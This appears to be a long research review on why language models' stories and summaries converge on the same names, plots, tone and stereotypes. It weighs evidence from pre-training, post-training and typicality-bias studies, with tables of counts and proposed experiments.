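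The story elements that models choose when offered options do not always match what they write. The models in Jung and colleagues' study chose urban settings 3.66 times as often as chance would predict, non-linear timelines 1.85 times as often, and settings in the distant past only 0.17 times as often. By contrast, gpt-4o-mini wrote about villages and lost traditions, and the models in StoryScope mostly told their stories in chronological order. The three studies used different models, so these results do not directly contradict each other. But they suggest that a model might write linear stories even though it does not avoid non-linear ones when offered them. If so, a more specific prompt could change the result.

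The task itself may favour style, because the models had to show that their choices were compatible. A melancholy tone can go with almost any plot, while two dramatic events may be hard to fit into one story. Jung and colleagues did not give the task to human writers, so it is unclear whether a novelist would choose differently. They also did not ask the models to write stories from the chosen constraints. They describe selection as a proxy and leave its relation to writing to future work.

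### Are the stories more alike than the prompt explains?

Researchers often describe model output as homogeneous, meaning that answers resemble one another more than they should. It is hard to say how much similarity is too much, because any two answers to the same question will have something in common, whoever writes them.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that the baseline, which consisted of answers to unrelated prompts, was too easy to beat. Two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and a recipe, so this comparison mostly shows that the answers share a prompt. The original study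 also had no human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, but they do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares open-ended answers from models and people in several languages and reports that the models' answers were more alike. A program scored how similar in meaning two answers to the same prompt were, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was 0.657 for answers from different people, 0.750 for answers from different models, and 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. Because people's answers to the same prompt are already fairly similar, a baseline of answers to unrelated prompts would wrongly count much of that similarity as homogeneity. The human baseline comes from only about three writers per prompt, and not all the answers were stories.

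For stories, the most careful test of the baseline is Payam's reanalysis of StoryScope. He compared pairs of stories by different models on 213 of its features. If two stories have the same kind of narrator, their distance on that feature is 0, and if not, it is 1. On a five-point scale, ratings of 2 and 4 are 0.5 apart. He averaged such distances for stories from the same prompt, and again for stories from different prompts with similar content. The Residual Convergence Index (RCI) expresses the gap between the two averages as a share of the second:

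RCI = (distance for similar prompts − distance for the same prompt) / distance for similar prompts

If stories from similar prompts are 0.50 apart on average and stories from the same prompt are 0.30 apart, the index is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.40, so sharing the exact prompt makes the stories 40% closer. An index of 0 would mean sharing the exact prompt made no difference.

Across 51,240 stories from 10,248 prompts, Payam's index averaged 0.409. When he left out the features that seemed most closely related to each prompt, the average fell only slightly, to 0.406. But this step can't have removed much of the prompt's influence, because it left out only about two of the 213 features per prompt, and the program that picked them was right only 62% of the time in borderline cases.

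A positive index does not prove that models share a tendency independent of the prompt, because models that only follow instructions would also produce one. For example, one prompt about a widow who inherits a farm might ask for her own account of making peace with her brother, and another for a detective's investigation of her husband's death. If five models followed these instructions, their stories would have similar narrators and endings within each prompt and different ones between the prompts, even if the models had no tendencies in common. Most of Payam's matched prompts differ in such ways. In one check of 360 pairs, only two had nearly equivalent narrative instructions.

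The index also fell with closer matches, to 0.25 for the 690 prompts that had a very similar neighbour and 0.17 for the 383 with the closest neighbours. Closer matching may not account for the whole drop, because the set of prompts also changed. Nobody knows whether the index would reach zero if the matches were perfect.

A low RCI would not rule out that the plot Rettberg and Wigers describe is universal, either. If every model ended every story with a village festival, the endings would match as well across prompts as within one. The distances between stories would shrink both within and across prompts, so the index might stay the same.

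The result also depends on who scores the stories. For a sample of 40 prompts and 14 features, the index was 0.380 when Payam calculated it from Gemini's answers and 0.187 when he used his own. The average distance between stories from the same prompt was 0.138 by Gemini's answers and 0.320 by Payam's. Either Gemini's answers miss differences that a person sees, or Payam saw differences that another reader would not. Independent readers would have to code the same stories to determine which explanation is right.

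StoryScope contains only one human story per prompt, so it cannot show how much two people's stories from the same prompt would differ. Measuring this would require several people to write from each prompt given to the models. If sharing a prompt also made people's stories about 40% closer, Payam's result would be what any group of writers produces. If the figure for people were much lower, the difference would need another explanation.

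### Stereotyped characters are a separate problem

Researchers need different measurements for repetitive plots and gender bias, because a model's stories can have either problem without the other. For example, a model can vary its plots and still give the brave parts to boys.

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) tested for gender stereotypes by asking 16 models for short bedtime stories, each with one main character and a clear moral. Each prompt named one of 35 countries and one of 12 storytellers, such as a grandmother or an uncle. Each came in two versions that differed only in whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Removing refusals and failed outputs left 62,873 stories.

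Researchers counted words from existing dictionaries of "agency", which covers acting and achieving, and "communion", which covers warmth and connection with others. After adjusting for the model, country and storyteller, they found that stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words. These stories also had 18.9% more words for high assertiveness and 14.4% fewer for high sociability. The prompt contained no information about the child's interests that could otherwise explain these differences.

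The difference is systematic but not large. More than 98% of the stories, whether for a daughter or a son, contained both agency and communion words, so a parent would probably not notice the difference in a single story. The counts also cover every character, so a brave dragon counts as much as a brave child. Three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs, and their impressions agreed with the word counts more closely for some traits than for others. Most importantly, the counts don't measure plot. A daughter and a son might both hear about a child who gets lost and finds the way home, with only the adjectives changed.

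Models can also leave gender out of stories, which such word counts would miss. ScienceAlert reports that Imani Finkley and colleagues at the University of Washington asked six models to continue stories about talking animals whose gender the prompt left open. Of 23,800 responses, 41% had male characters, 2% had female ones, and 57% avoided gender. Male animals appeared nearly 19 times as often as female ones in the models' stories, compared with about twice as often in a recent analysis of 300 popular children's books. People who received the same prompts also wrote about female animals more often than the models did, so the prompts cannot explain the whole imbalance.

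## Do these habits come from the training text or from later tuning?

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched an open model's training text for a set of names, places and jobs that keep turning up in stories written by models.

Researchers sent each of five almost identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times to each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo 3's training data, while the other three developers keep theirs private. In one of Gemini's stories, Elias has kept a lighthouse on a needle of rock for forty years and tends a glowing ball of nebula instead of a lamp. The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Of Claude's stories, 56% have the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's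 Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno used another model to pick out the names, places and jobs in every story, then a statistical test to separate the most common words from the rest. This gave eleven core words: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. The last six add little to that figure, since each appears in less than 7% of stories.

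### Looking for Elias in the training text

The table gives occurrences per million words for some of the core words. The figures for novels come from 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021. The last two columns cover the parts of OLMo 3's training data that a classifier marked as fiction.

| Word | Model stories | Novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
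| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the model stories as in the novels (2,428 / 2.7), about 600 times as frequent as in pre-training fiction, and 46 times as frequent as in post-training fiction. Hamilton and Mimno chose the words for being common in model stories, so some excess is inevitable, but that alone would hardly produce gaps this large, and neither would mistakes by the classifier. In a test, a quarter of the passages it marked as fiction were something else. Even if only one marked passage in ten were fiction, and those passages contained every "Elias", the rate in pre-training fiction would be 40 per million, compared with 2,428 per million in the model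 stories.

The post-training text is a more plausible source for the names than for the setting. "Elias" is 13 times as frequent there as in pre-training fiction, and "Elara" is 90 times as frequent. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as frequent, and "keeper" is less frequent.

Hamilton and Mimno also counted how many stories in each stage of OLMo 3's post-training contain a core word:

| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
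|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning (imitating example answers) | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference tuning (learning from pairs of answers) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (earning rewards for answers) | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

If OLMo simply copied the overall frequency, about 4 in every 100 of its stories would contain a core word. The 88.3% is an average over four models, but even if every story by the other three contained a core word, OLMo's own share would have to be at least 53% (2,660 of its 5,000 stories). That is about 14 times the share in its post-training stories. This result counts against the simplest version of Rigby and colleagues' hypothesis, that models show whatever patterns are common in human writing.

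### What the counts leave open

Most of the stories in the post-training data answer quite different requests. About three quarters come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and its derivatives. Hamilton and Mimno found a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. A user who asks for a story about a particular cartoon character will not get one about Elias. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 78,958 stories answer a bare request such as "Write a story", and that half of those contain a core word. A model that copied the usual answers to bare requests would then use a core word half the time when given one, although under 4% of all the stories contain a core word. So the counts rule out the possibility that the model copies overall frequencies, but not that it copies the frequencies for a particular kind of prompt. Hamilton and Mimno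 mention that more complex prompts produced similar behaviour, which makes this explanation less likely, but they give no figures.

The habit also depends on the test conditions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that "Elara" and "Elias" almost disappeared under one condition. Each model's most common names appeared 3 to 13 times in 200 stories, compared with 30 to 75 times at baseline for the worst-affected models.

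The rise from 3.0% to 10.9% is weaker evidence than it seems that the later stages of tuning are responsible. Where the data contained pairs of answers, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted one. Preference tuning makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so if the rejected stories mention Elias just as often, the pairs don't train the model to favour the name. In reinforcement learning, the rewards are for answers the model generates itself, so it may not be trained to imitate the stories stored in the dataset.

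Nobody retrained OLMo 3 without the roughly 3,000 stories that contain core words, so those stories may have caused the habit or may be another symptom of it. For Claude, Gemini and GPT, the link to the training data is a guess based on similar behaviour. Hamilton and Mimno write that all current models have probably used the same preference data, but they can check this only for OLMo.

### The same model before and after tuning

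Comparing a base model with its tuned versions gives more direct evidence about when stories become alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for 13 versions of OLMo 3. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different in meaning, from 1 (all the same) to 16 (all unrelated).

On story prompts, the base model produced 6.9 effectively different stories, the highest figure for any of the 15 tasks. The two fully tuned assistants, Think and Instruct, produced about 2.6. Their wording did not become less varied, and Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so it told similar stories in more varied words. An automatic grader picked the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, which suggests why developers might accept less varied stories.

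Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different stages. The table shows each stage's effect, averaged over all 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think was trained on worked answers from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from several sources. Instruct's training started from the Think model as it stood after supervised tuning, so the two versions are not fully independent.

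These results count somewhat against the idea that preference data made OLMo write about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno tested a Think model, and nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened before preference tuning. The model could still have settled on one kind of story during supervised tuning and changed the hero's name to Elias later, because a measure of variety does not show which stories the model writes.

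Six other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. On story prompts, they kept about 100% of the base model's variety, but the grader preferred their stories only about half the time. Their rewards were unrelated to creative writing, so this does not show that reinforcement learning that rewards stories would be harmless.

Not all other model families show the same pattern as OLMo 3. In Tulu 3, built from Llama-3.1-70B, a different measure of variety fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this loss of variety is not inevitable, and that some models give answers that are too varied on some datasets.

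### A recognisable style appears after tuning

Tuning also changes the wording of stories. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their tuned versions continue the openings of human texts, including fiction, news and college essays. They kept only continuations close in length to the human original. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. The tuned continuations also shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large collection of text from before 2023.

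The base models and tuned models received slightly different prompts. The base models continued a text, while the tuned ones got an instruction in their usual chat format. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same raw text, the tuned versions' detection rates were still higher, by 31 to 90 percentage points, so the prompt explains only part of the gap. The low rates for base models may also reflect how detectors work, since a detector trained mainly on assistants' answers may miss whatever is artificial about a base model's prose.

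Anand and colleagues then looked for the style in the models' internal activity. They averaged a tuned model's activity while it wrote, subtracted the base model's average, and removed the resulting direction from the tuned model's activity as it generated new text. For Gemma-2-9B, Pangram's detection rate fell from 100% to 2%. In a check on four models, removing random directions lowered the rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. Removing the style direction left the text mostly relevant and fluent, though a little less so than before. In some tuned models, part of what people recognise as AI style therefore corresponds to an identifiable direction in the model's activity.

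In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, however, the same procedure lowered the rate only from 95.6% to 89.8%, so it offers no simple way to locate the source of Elias in that model. Anand and colleagues also measured wording rather than plots or characters, and compared each base model with the finished assistant. They point out that the style could come from the example answers, the preference tuning, the safety rules or the chat format.

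### Do raters prefer familiar text?

One explanation for the loss of variety is that people rate familiar text too highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias, and in *Verbalized Sampling* they express it as a formula:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model would give that answer, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, an answer that is more likely under the base model gets extra reward, even if it is no better than a less likely one.

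One test used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating to see whether people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated effect of typicality (α) was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation above average in typicality was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one equally far below.

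This supports the claim that α is positive, at least for these data, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A typical answer may also be clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to prefer it. HelpSteer's ratings measure helpfulness, so they do not directly show how people judge stories.

Even a small preference can have a large effect. Preference tuning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the best strategy under Zhang and colleagues' formula is to raise the base model's probabilities to a power γ:

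π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

Suppose a base model calls a hero Edmund 30% of the time and uses seven other names 10% of the time each. If γ is 3, Edmund's weight becomes 0.3³ = 0.027 and each other name's weight becomes 0.1³ = 0.001. The weights add up to 0.034, so the tuned model uses Edmund 0.027 / 0.034 = 79% of the time, even though no rater compared the names.

Real models can be even more one-sided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested tuned models on prompts for which every option should be equally likely, and found that they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The paper traces this to post-training as well.

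Typicality bias explains why variety falls, but not readily why the name "Elias" is so common. Raising probabilities to a power makes the base model's likely outputs even more likely, and "Elias" is a rare name in novels and web fiction. The explanation therefore works only if the base model is already likely to use "Elias" when a prompt asks for a story without giving details. Hamilton and Mimno didn't test OLMo 3's base model, so nobody knows whether it is.

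Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several stories with their probabilities (five, for example) instead of one story. This raised the average variety score for stories from 22.2 to 34.7. But asking for a list of stories without probabilities raised it to 29.6, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. Its success is therefore poor evidence for the theory behind it, though it does show that tuned models can still produce many of the stories they rarely produce when asked for only one.

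### Safe stories and borrowed ones

Hamilton and Mimno suggest a different mechanism but leave testing it to future work. Many of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contain adult content or copyrighted characters. If tuning teaches the model to avoid these, harmless stories like one about a lonely lighthouse keeper may be among the few it can still write.

Avoidance would have to be extremely strong to explain the habit by itself. It would have to exclude about 93% of the post-training stories, but none with a core word, for core words to appear in 53% of the remaining stories. The excluded stories would include many harmless ones about bears, schools or football. Milder avoidance could still contribute if another process, such as typicality bias, then narrowed the choice further.

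Models may also learn the habit from other models. Karouzos and colleagues report that OLMo 3's supervised tuning used answers from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and several of OpenAI's models. The name "Elara" is practically absent from the novels but appears 108 times per million words in the post-training fiction, which suggests that it came from other models. Learning from other models would also help explain why models from competing companies use the same names, though it cannot explain how the first model came to favour them.

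Text written by models also gets into the sources of pre-training data, which makes the effects of the two stages harder to separate. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) lists web pages and books containing two other names typical of models, Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez. Both are recurring heroes of a Kindle series whose supposed author has 88 books on Amazon and an AI-generated biography. If future developers collect such books, a habit that arose in one model's tuning will become part of the next model's pre-training.

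### The case for pre-training

None of these mechanisms works without pre-training. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, already has internal features that respond to how narrative a text is. Zhang and colleagues' formula also implies that tuning can only select among stories the base model could already produce, because a probability of zero stays zero when raised to any positive power.

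The argument is sound but proves less than it may seem to. A language model gives almost every sequence of words some chance. Even at 2 mentions per million words, the name Elias would appear millions of times in a pre-training corpus of trillions of words, so there was plenty for tuning to select from. But if tuning can turn a rare name into the hero's name in a quarter of all stories, it is natural to say that tuning caused the habit, even though the name was already in the pre-training text.

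An experiment on other biases gives stronger evidence that biases come from pre-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that had shown different biases after tuning. They used a method called cross-tuning, in which they tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other model's. They ran every combination with three random seeds, then scored the tuned models on 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number in the question influence the answer.

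Models with the same base had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data did not determine the biases. Grouping models by base gave a clustering score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The score can range from −1 to 1, so even the best grouping was loose. The pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

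This finding may not fully apply to stories, because Itzhak and colleagues studied judgements and decisions. They also did not vary preference tuning, the stage that typicality bias is supposed to affect. OLMo and T5 have different architectures, so training text may not be the only reason the biases depended on the base model.

### An experiment that would decide

An easy first step would be to give Hamilton and Mimno's prompts to OLMo 3's base model and each public version after it, then count the core words. This would show at which stage the name Elias appears. A base model may not treat "Write a story" as a request, so researchers would also have to give every version the same neutral opening to continue.

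To find the cause, they would have to change the training text. They could exchange two names, turning every Elias into Tobias and every Tobias into Elias, in a copy of the pre-training text and a copy of the post-training text. Unlike deleting stories, this would leave the plots and the amount of fiction unchanged. Training four models on the different combinations would give clear predictions:

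| Pre-training text | Post-training text | Hero if pre-training decides | Hero if post-training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Elias | Elias |
| Original | Exchanged | Elias | Tobias |
| Exchanged | Original | Tobias | Elias |
| Exchanged | Exchanged | Tobias | Tobias |

If both stages contribute, Elias should be less common in the two mixed models than in the fully original model but more common than in the fully exchanged one. The models would probably have to be small, because Itzhak and colleagues considered pre-training the same model on different texts too costly for their own study. The comparison would be meaningless unless the small models also showed the original habit. Training each combination several times would also be important, because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases changed substantially with the random seed.

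The same design could test typicality bias. Researchers would keep the base model and the prompts fixed but choose the preference pairs so that the more typical story wins only half the time. If raters' preference for familiar stories causes the narrowing, the tuned model's stories should stay more varied than they do after ordinary preference tuning.

Researchers can easily swap names in the training text, but to test a habit such as blaming one person for a failure, they would have to rewrite whole accounts. They could train one model on accounts that blame individuals and another on accounts of the same events that describe several causes. They would then give each finished model the five facts about Corvin Lamps and count how often it blames Ruth Olsen.

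## Do story habits affect retelling, summarising and explaining?

When a user supplies the facts, researchers can check what a model's answer dropped, added or rearranged, which they cannot do when the model writes fiction. But a difference from the source does not by itself show a story habit. Every summary leaves something out, and a model may keep the dramatic parts because they matter most.

### Retelling a retelling

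Psychologists use a written version of the telephone game to study what people remember and pass on. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on, while researchers record which details remain. In these experiments, bad events tend to remain through more retellings than good ones.

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT the material from five earlier experiments with people. They registered their predictions in advance and used the version of ChatGPT available in January 2023. They asked the model to make the story shorter and told it that it could omit information. They fed each summary back with the same prompt until the model had made three, and ran five such chains for each experiment. Coders then marked which pieces of the original information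 each summary contained.

The last column gives the estimated difference in how much of each kind of content the model kept, in percentage points.

| Text | Kept more often | Kept less often | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple invite the husband's boss to dinner | Details that fit gender stereotypes, such as the wife cooking | Details that don't, such as her going out for drinks | 6 |
| A girl flies to Australia | Bad events, such as sitting beside a man with a cold | Good events, such as a move to business class | 12 |
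| A student's life at university | Social information, such as an affair with a professor | Other information, such as waking up late | 32 |
| Reports on products such as a running shoe | Threats, such as sprained ankles | Other statements, such as that the fabric may smell | 52 |
| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social or biologically strange events | Other content | 8 |

The story about the flight also contained ambiguous details. For instance, a man takes an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. Like the people in the original experiment, the model mostly gave these details a negative meaning.

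Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a model has no evolved mind, so its biases can come only from its training material, which people with these biases wrote and passed on. But they did not examine any training text, and they leave out post-training, which ChatGPT also went through.

The choice of texts suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the details that survived were the important ones. An affair with a professor matters more to a student's story than a missed lecture, and someone buying running shoes needs to hear about sprained ankles before smelly fabric. A good editor with no special interest in gossip or danger would make the same choices. Running each chain five times doesn't separate the two explanations, because the texts stay the same. Researchers would need stories in which the threatening details are trivial and the dull ones are important. Even the interpretation of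 the man with the bag as a thief may reflect ordinary usage, since "taking an old woman's bag" usually suggests theft.

Most of the changes happened in the first summary, so the results are relevant to ordinary summaries as well as long chains. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in ChatGPT's retellings. Three people had retold each of 116 short stories in turn, and the researchers gave ChatGPT the same stories and instructions. ChatGPT shortened the stories at the first step and changed little afterwards. In the human chains, 55% to 60% of the words and concepts were new at every step.

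One of the stories describes a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after a grandchild, and whose neighbours politely escape his talk about politics. By the third retelling, people had invented fights between the couple over politics and made these the reason she prefers to be with the grandson. ChatGPT's third version adds no quarrel and keeps the neighbours, but it reports their excuse of having work to do as if it were true. In this example, at least, people rather than the model added a cause that made the story more coherent.

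Readers' ratings of the stories' emotions stayed stable in both groups. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that bad events survive better, because the writers' instructions asked for either a happy or a sad story, so there was less need to choose between good and bad events within one text.

### What a newer model keeps

Chains can also reveal tendencies that are too weak to notice in one answer. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts along chains. It found that models pull texts towards typical levels of these properties, and that the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length.

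Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used much longer chains and a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave the model a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each chain repeated this step 100 times, passing each result to a fresh copy of the model, and they ran 100 chains for each text. The study does not directly replicate Acerbi and Stubbersfield's work, because its texts, prompt and measurements are all different.

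One text, an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, shrank from 195 words to about 50. On average, fewer than nine of the 26 details that Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked survived. The city's name always survived. Quotations and hedges, such as the remark that the budget was "likely to increase", mostly disappeared within three steps.

Ghafouri and Ferrara call the names, places and sums of money that survived "narrative anchors", but any short news item needs them, whether or not it tells a story. Only 1% of the people who read the final version could identify the councilman who opposed the plan, while 78% knew how much it would cost. That councilman, Robert Tran, votes against the plan and warns of cost overruns. He is the article's obvious antagonist, so a preference for drama should have kept him in.

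Another text presented three views about how organisations should handle personal data. It began as an account of what different people think and often ended as a framework with "pillars" or "key principles". An LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) scored the text from 1 (viewpoints that people hold) to 5 (an analytical structure), and the average rose from 1.33 at the start to 3.29 at the end. If anything, this change makes the text less like a story, because it no longer includes the people who disagree with one another.

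The results for emotion come closer to a story habit. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 steps, the judge still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry, but only 4% of the disgusted ones as disgusted. In the last instruction, they asked the model to share the text with a human reader. The judge then classified only 27% of the originally anxious posts as anxious and 55% as hopeful.

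A separate rating of how positive these posts were rose from 2.55 to 5.14 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. This rating helps rule out the possibility that the posts were merely flat, since the judge had to choose among five emotions and had no neutral option. The hopeful turn resembles the endings in acceptance and reconciliation that other researchers found in model-written stories, but tuning is at least as good an explanation as a storytelling habit. A single request that mentioned a human reader changed the anxious posts more than 100 requests that mentioned an AI agent did, and an assistant tuned to be helpful may well produce reassuring text for people. Ghafouri and Ferrara favour this explanation but did not compare models before and after tuning.

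### How to score a shift of framing

A summary can be accurate in every detail and still change the emphasis. Take the failure of Corvin Lamps, and suppose a model writes, "The company closed in November, after Ruth Olsen, appointed director in January, turned down a bank loan." Nothing in it is false. To score its framing, a researcher first sorts the facts in the source by the explanation they belong to. Two facts concern the director (her appointment and the loan), and two concern the market (the lost customer and the price of aluminium). The researcher then calculates how much of each frame the summary keeps:

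Fidelity of a frame = its facts in the summary / its facts in the source

Here the director's frame scores 2/2 = 1 and the market's scores 0/2 = 0. One summary proves little, because a summary has to leave something out. A proper test needs many summaries of the same length, from sources that give both frames equal weight.

Ghafouri and Ferrara used this kind of score for texts on two political questions, whether to allow apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text contained two arguments for and two against, and the researchers listed eight pieces of content for each argument. One argument on each side was "strong", meaning people readily think of it and find it persuasive. After 100 steps, the texts kept 25% of the content of strong arguments and 14% of the content of weak ones. They kept about as much of the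 content of arguments for (19%) as of arguments against (20%).

When each argument travelled through a chain alone, the advantage of strong arguments shrank to 4 percentage points for housing and disappeared for the speaker. The selection therefore happened mostly when arguments competed for space, as expected from a program that condenses a text to its main points. This selection can still affect readers. People who read the final text about the speaker rated safety a more important consideration than those who read the original (4.43 against 4.00 out of 5), although their support for hosting the speaker hardly differed.

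Fidelity measures omissions, so it doesn't detect distortions caused by additions. A summary could keep all five facts about Corvin Lamps, score 1 on both frames, and still blame Olsen by adding "because of her pride". Researchers therefore also need to list the claims and causal links that the summary adds.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

Scientific summaries offer a well-measured example of such additions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles that the models had summarised. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

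- The summary turns a result about a specified group or number of people into a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present. In one example, coffee that "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became coffee that "does not significantly increase" them.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

One study found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two doses and reported no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

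Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as generalised if its conclusions had at least one of the three features. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalised, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Matching each summary with its own source gives the same net increase, since 48 summaries broadened a restricted conclusion and three narrowed a broad one:

65 − 20 = 48 − 3 = 45

The table shows this net increase per 100 abstracts for four models. Some prompts asked for a summary, and others also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

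| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse, except with Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, which reviews research for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models. These experts wrote for other experts, so the gap might have been smaller if the human summaries had come from a university press office.

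The score measures how broad a claim is, not whether the evidence supports it. Changing the tense may be harmless if the result holds generally. But the user asked for a summary, which should keep the source's cautious wording.

A story habit explains these results poorly. Stories describe particular events, usually in the past, but these summaries turn such events into general claims in the present tense. "The patients in this trial improved" is closer to a story than "the drug is effective". The need to be brief explains more, because omitting doses, durations and descriptions of the participants saves space. But changing "did" to "does" saves no space, and the human experts also had to be brief.

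Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models overgeneralise partly because of preference tuning, since raters may reward confident answers that seem widely applicable. The large differences between models fit this explanation, but the models differ in much besides tuning. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that models may have learned the habit from scientists, who often overgeneralise their own results. Giving the same abstracts to a base model and its tuned versions would help decide between these explanations.

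Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always picks the most probable word, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. This suggests that the careful wording was often the more probable one, and that randomness led the models away from it. That would be odd if the models had a strong bias towards broad claims.

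Models may pull texts towards moderate confidence rather than make them ever more confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent ten texts about artificial sweeteners through their chains, some full of hedges and others calling the benefits a "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so the hedged texts became firmer and the assertive ones milder. If this happens to every text, a model would make a cautious scientific abstract sound too sure, even though it would tone down an advertisement.

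### Does what comes first become the cause?

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell from a short narrative what caused what. They began with a chain of causes, such as an art exhibition that leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. A model then turned the chain into a narrative in one of two orders. The forward version starts with the exhibition. The reverse version starts with the fundraiser and traces it back to the wine tasting, then to the exhibition. Both versions state the causes outright. In a check of 100 narratives, researchers who had not seen the chains could reconstruct the right causal order 98% of the time.

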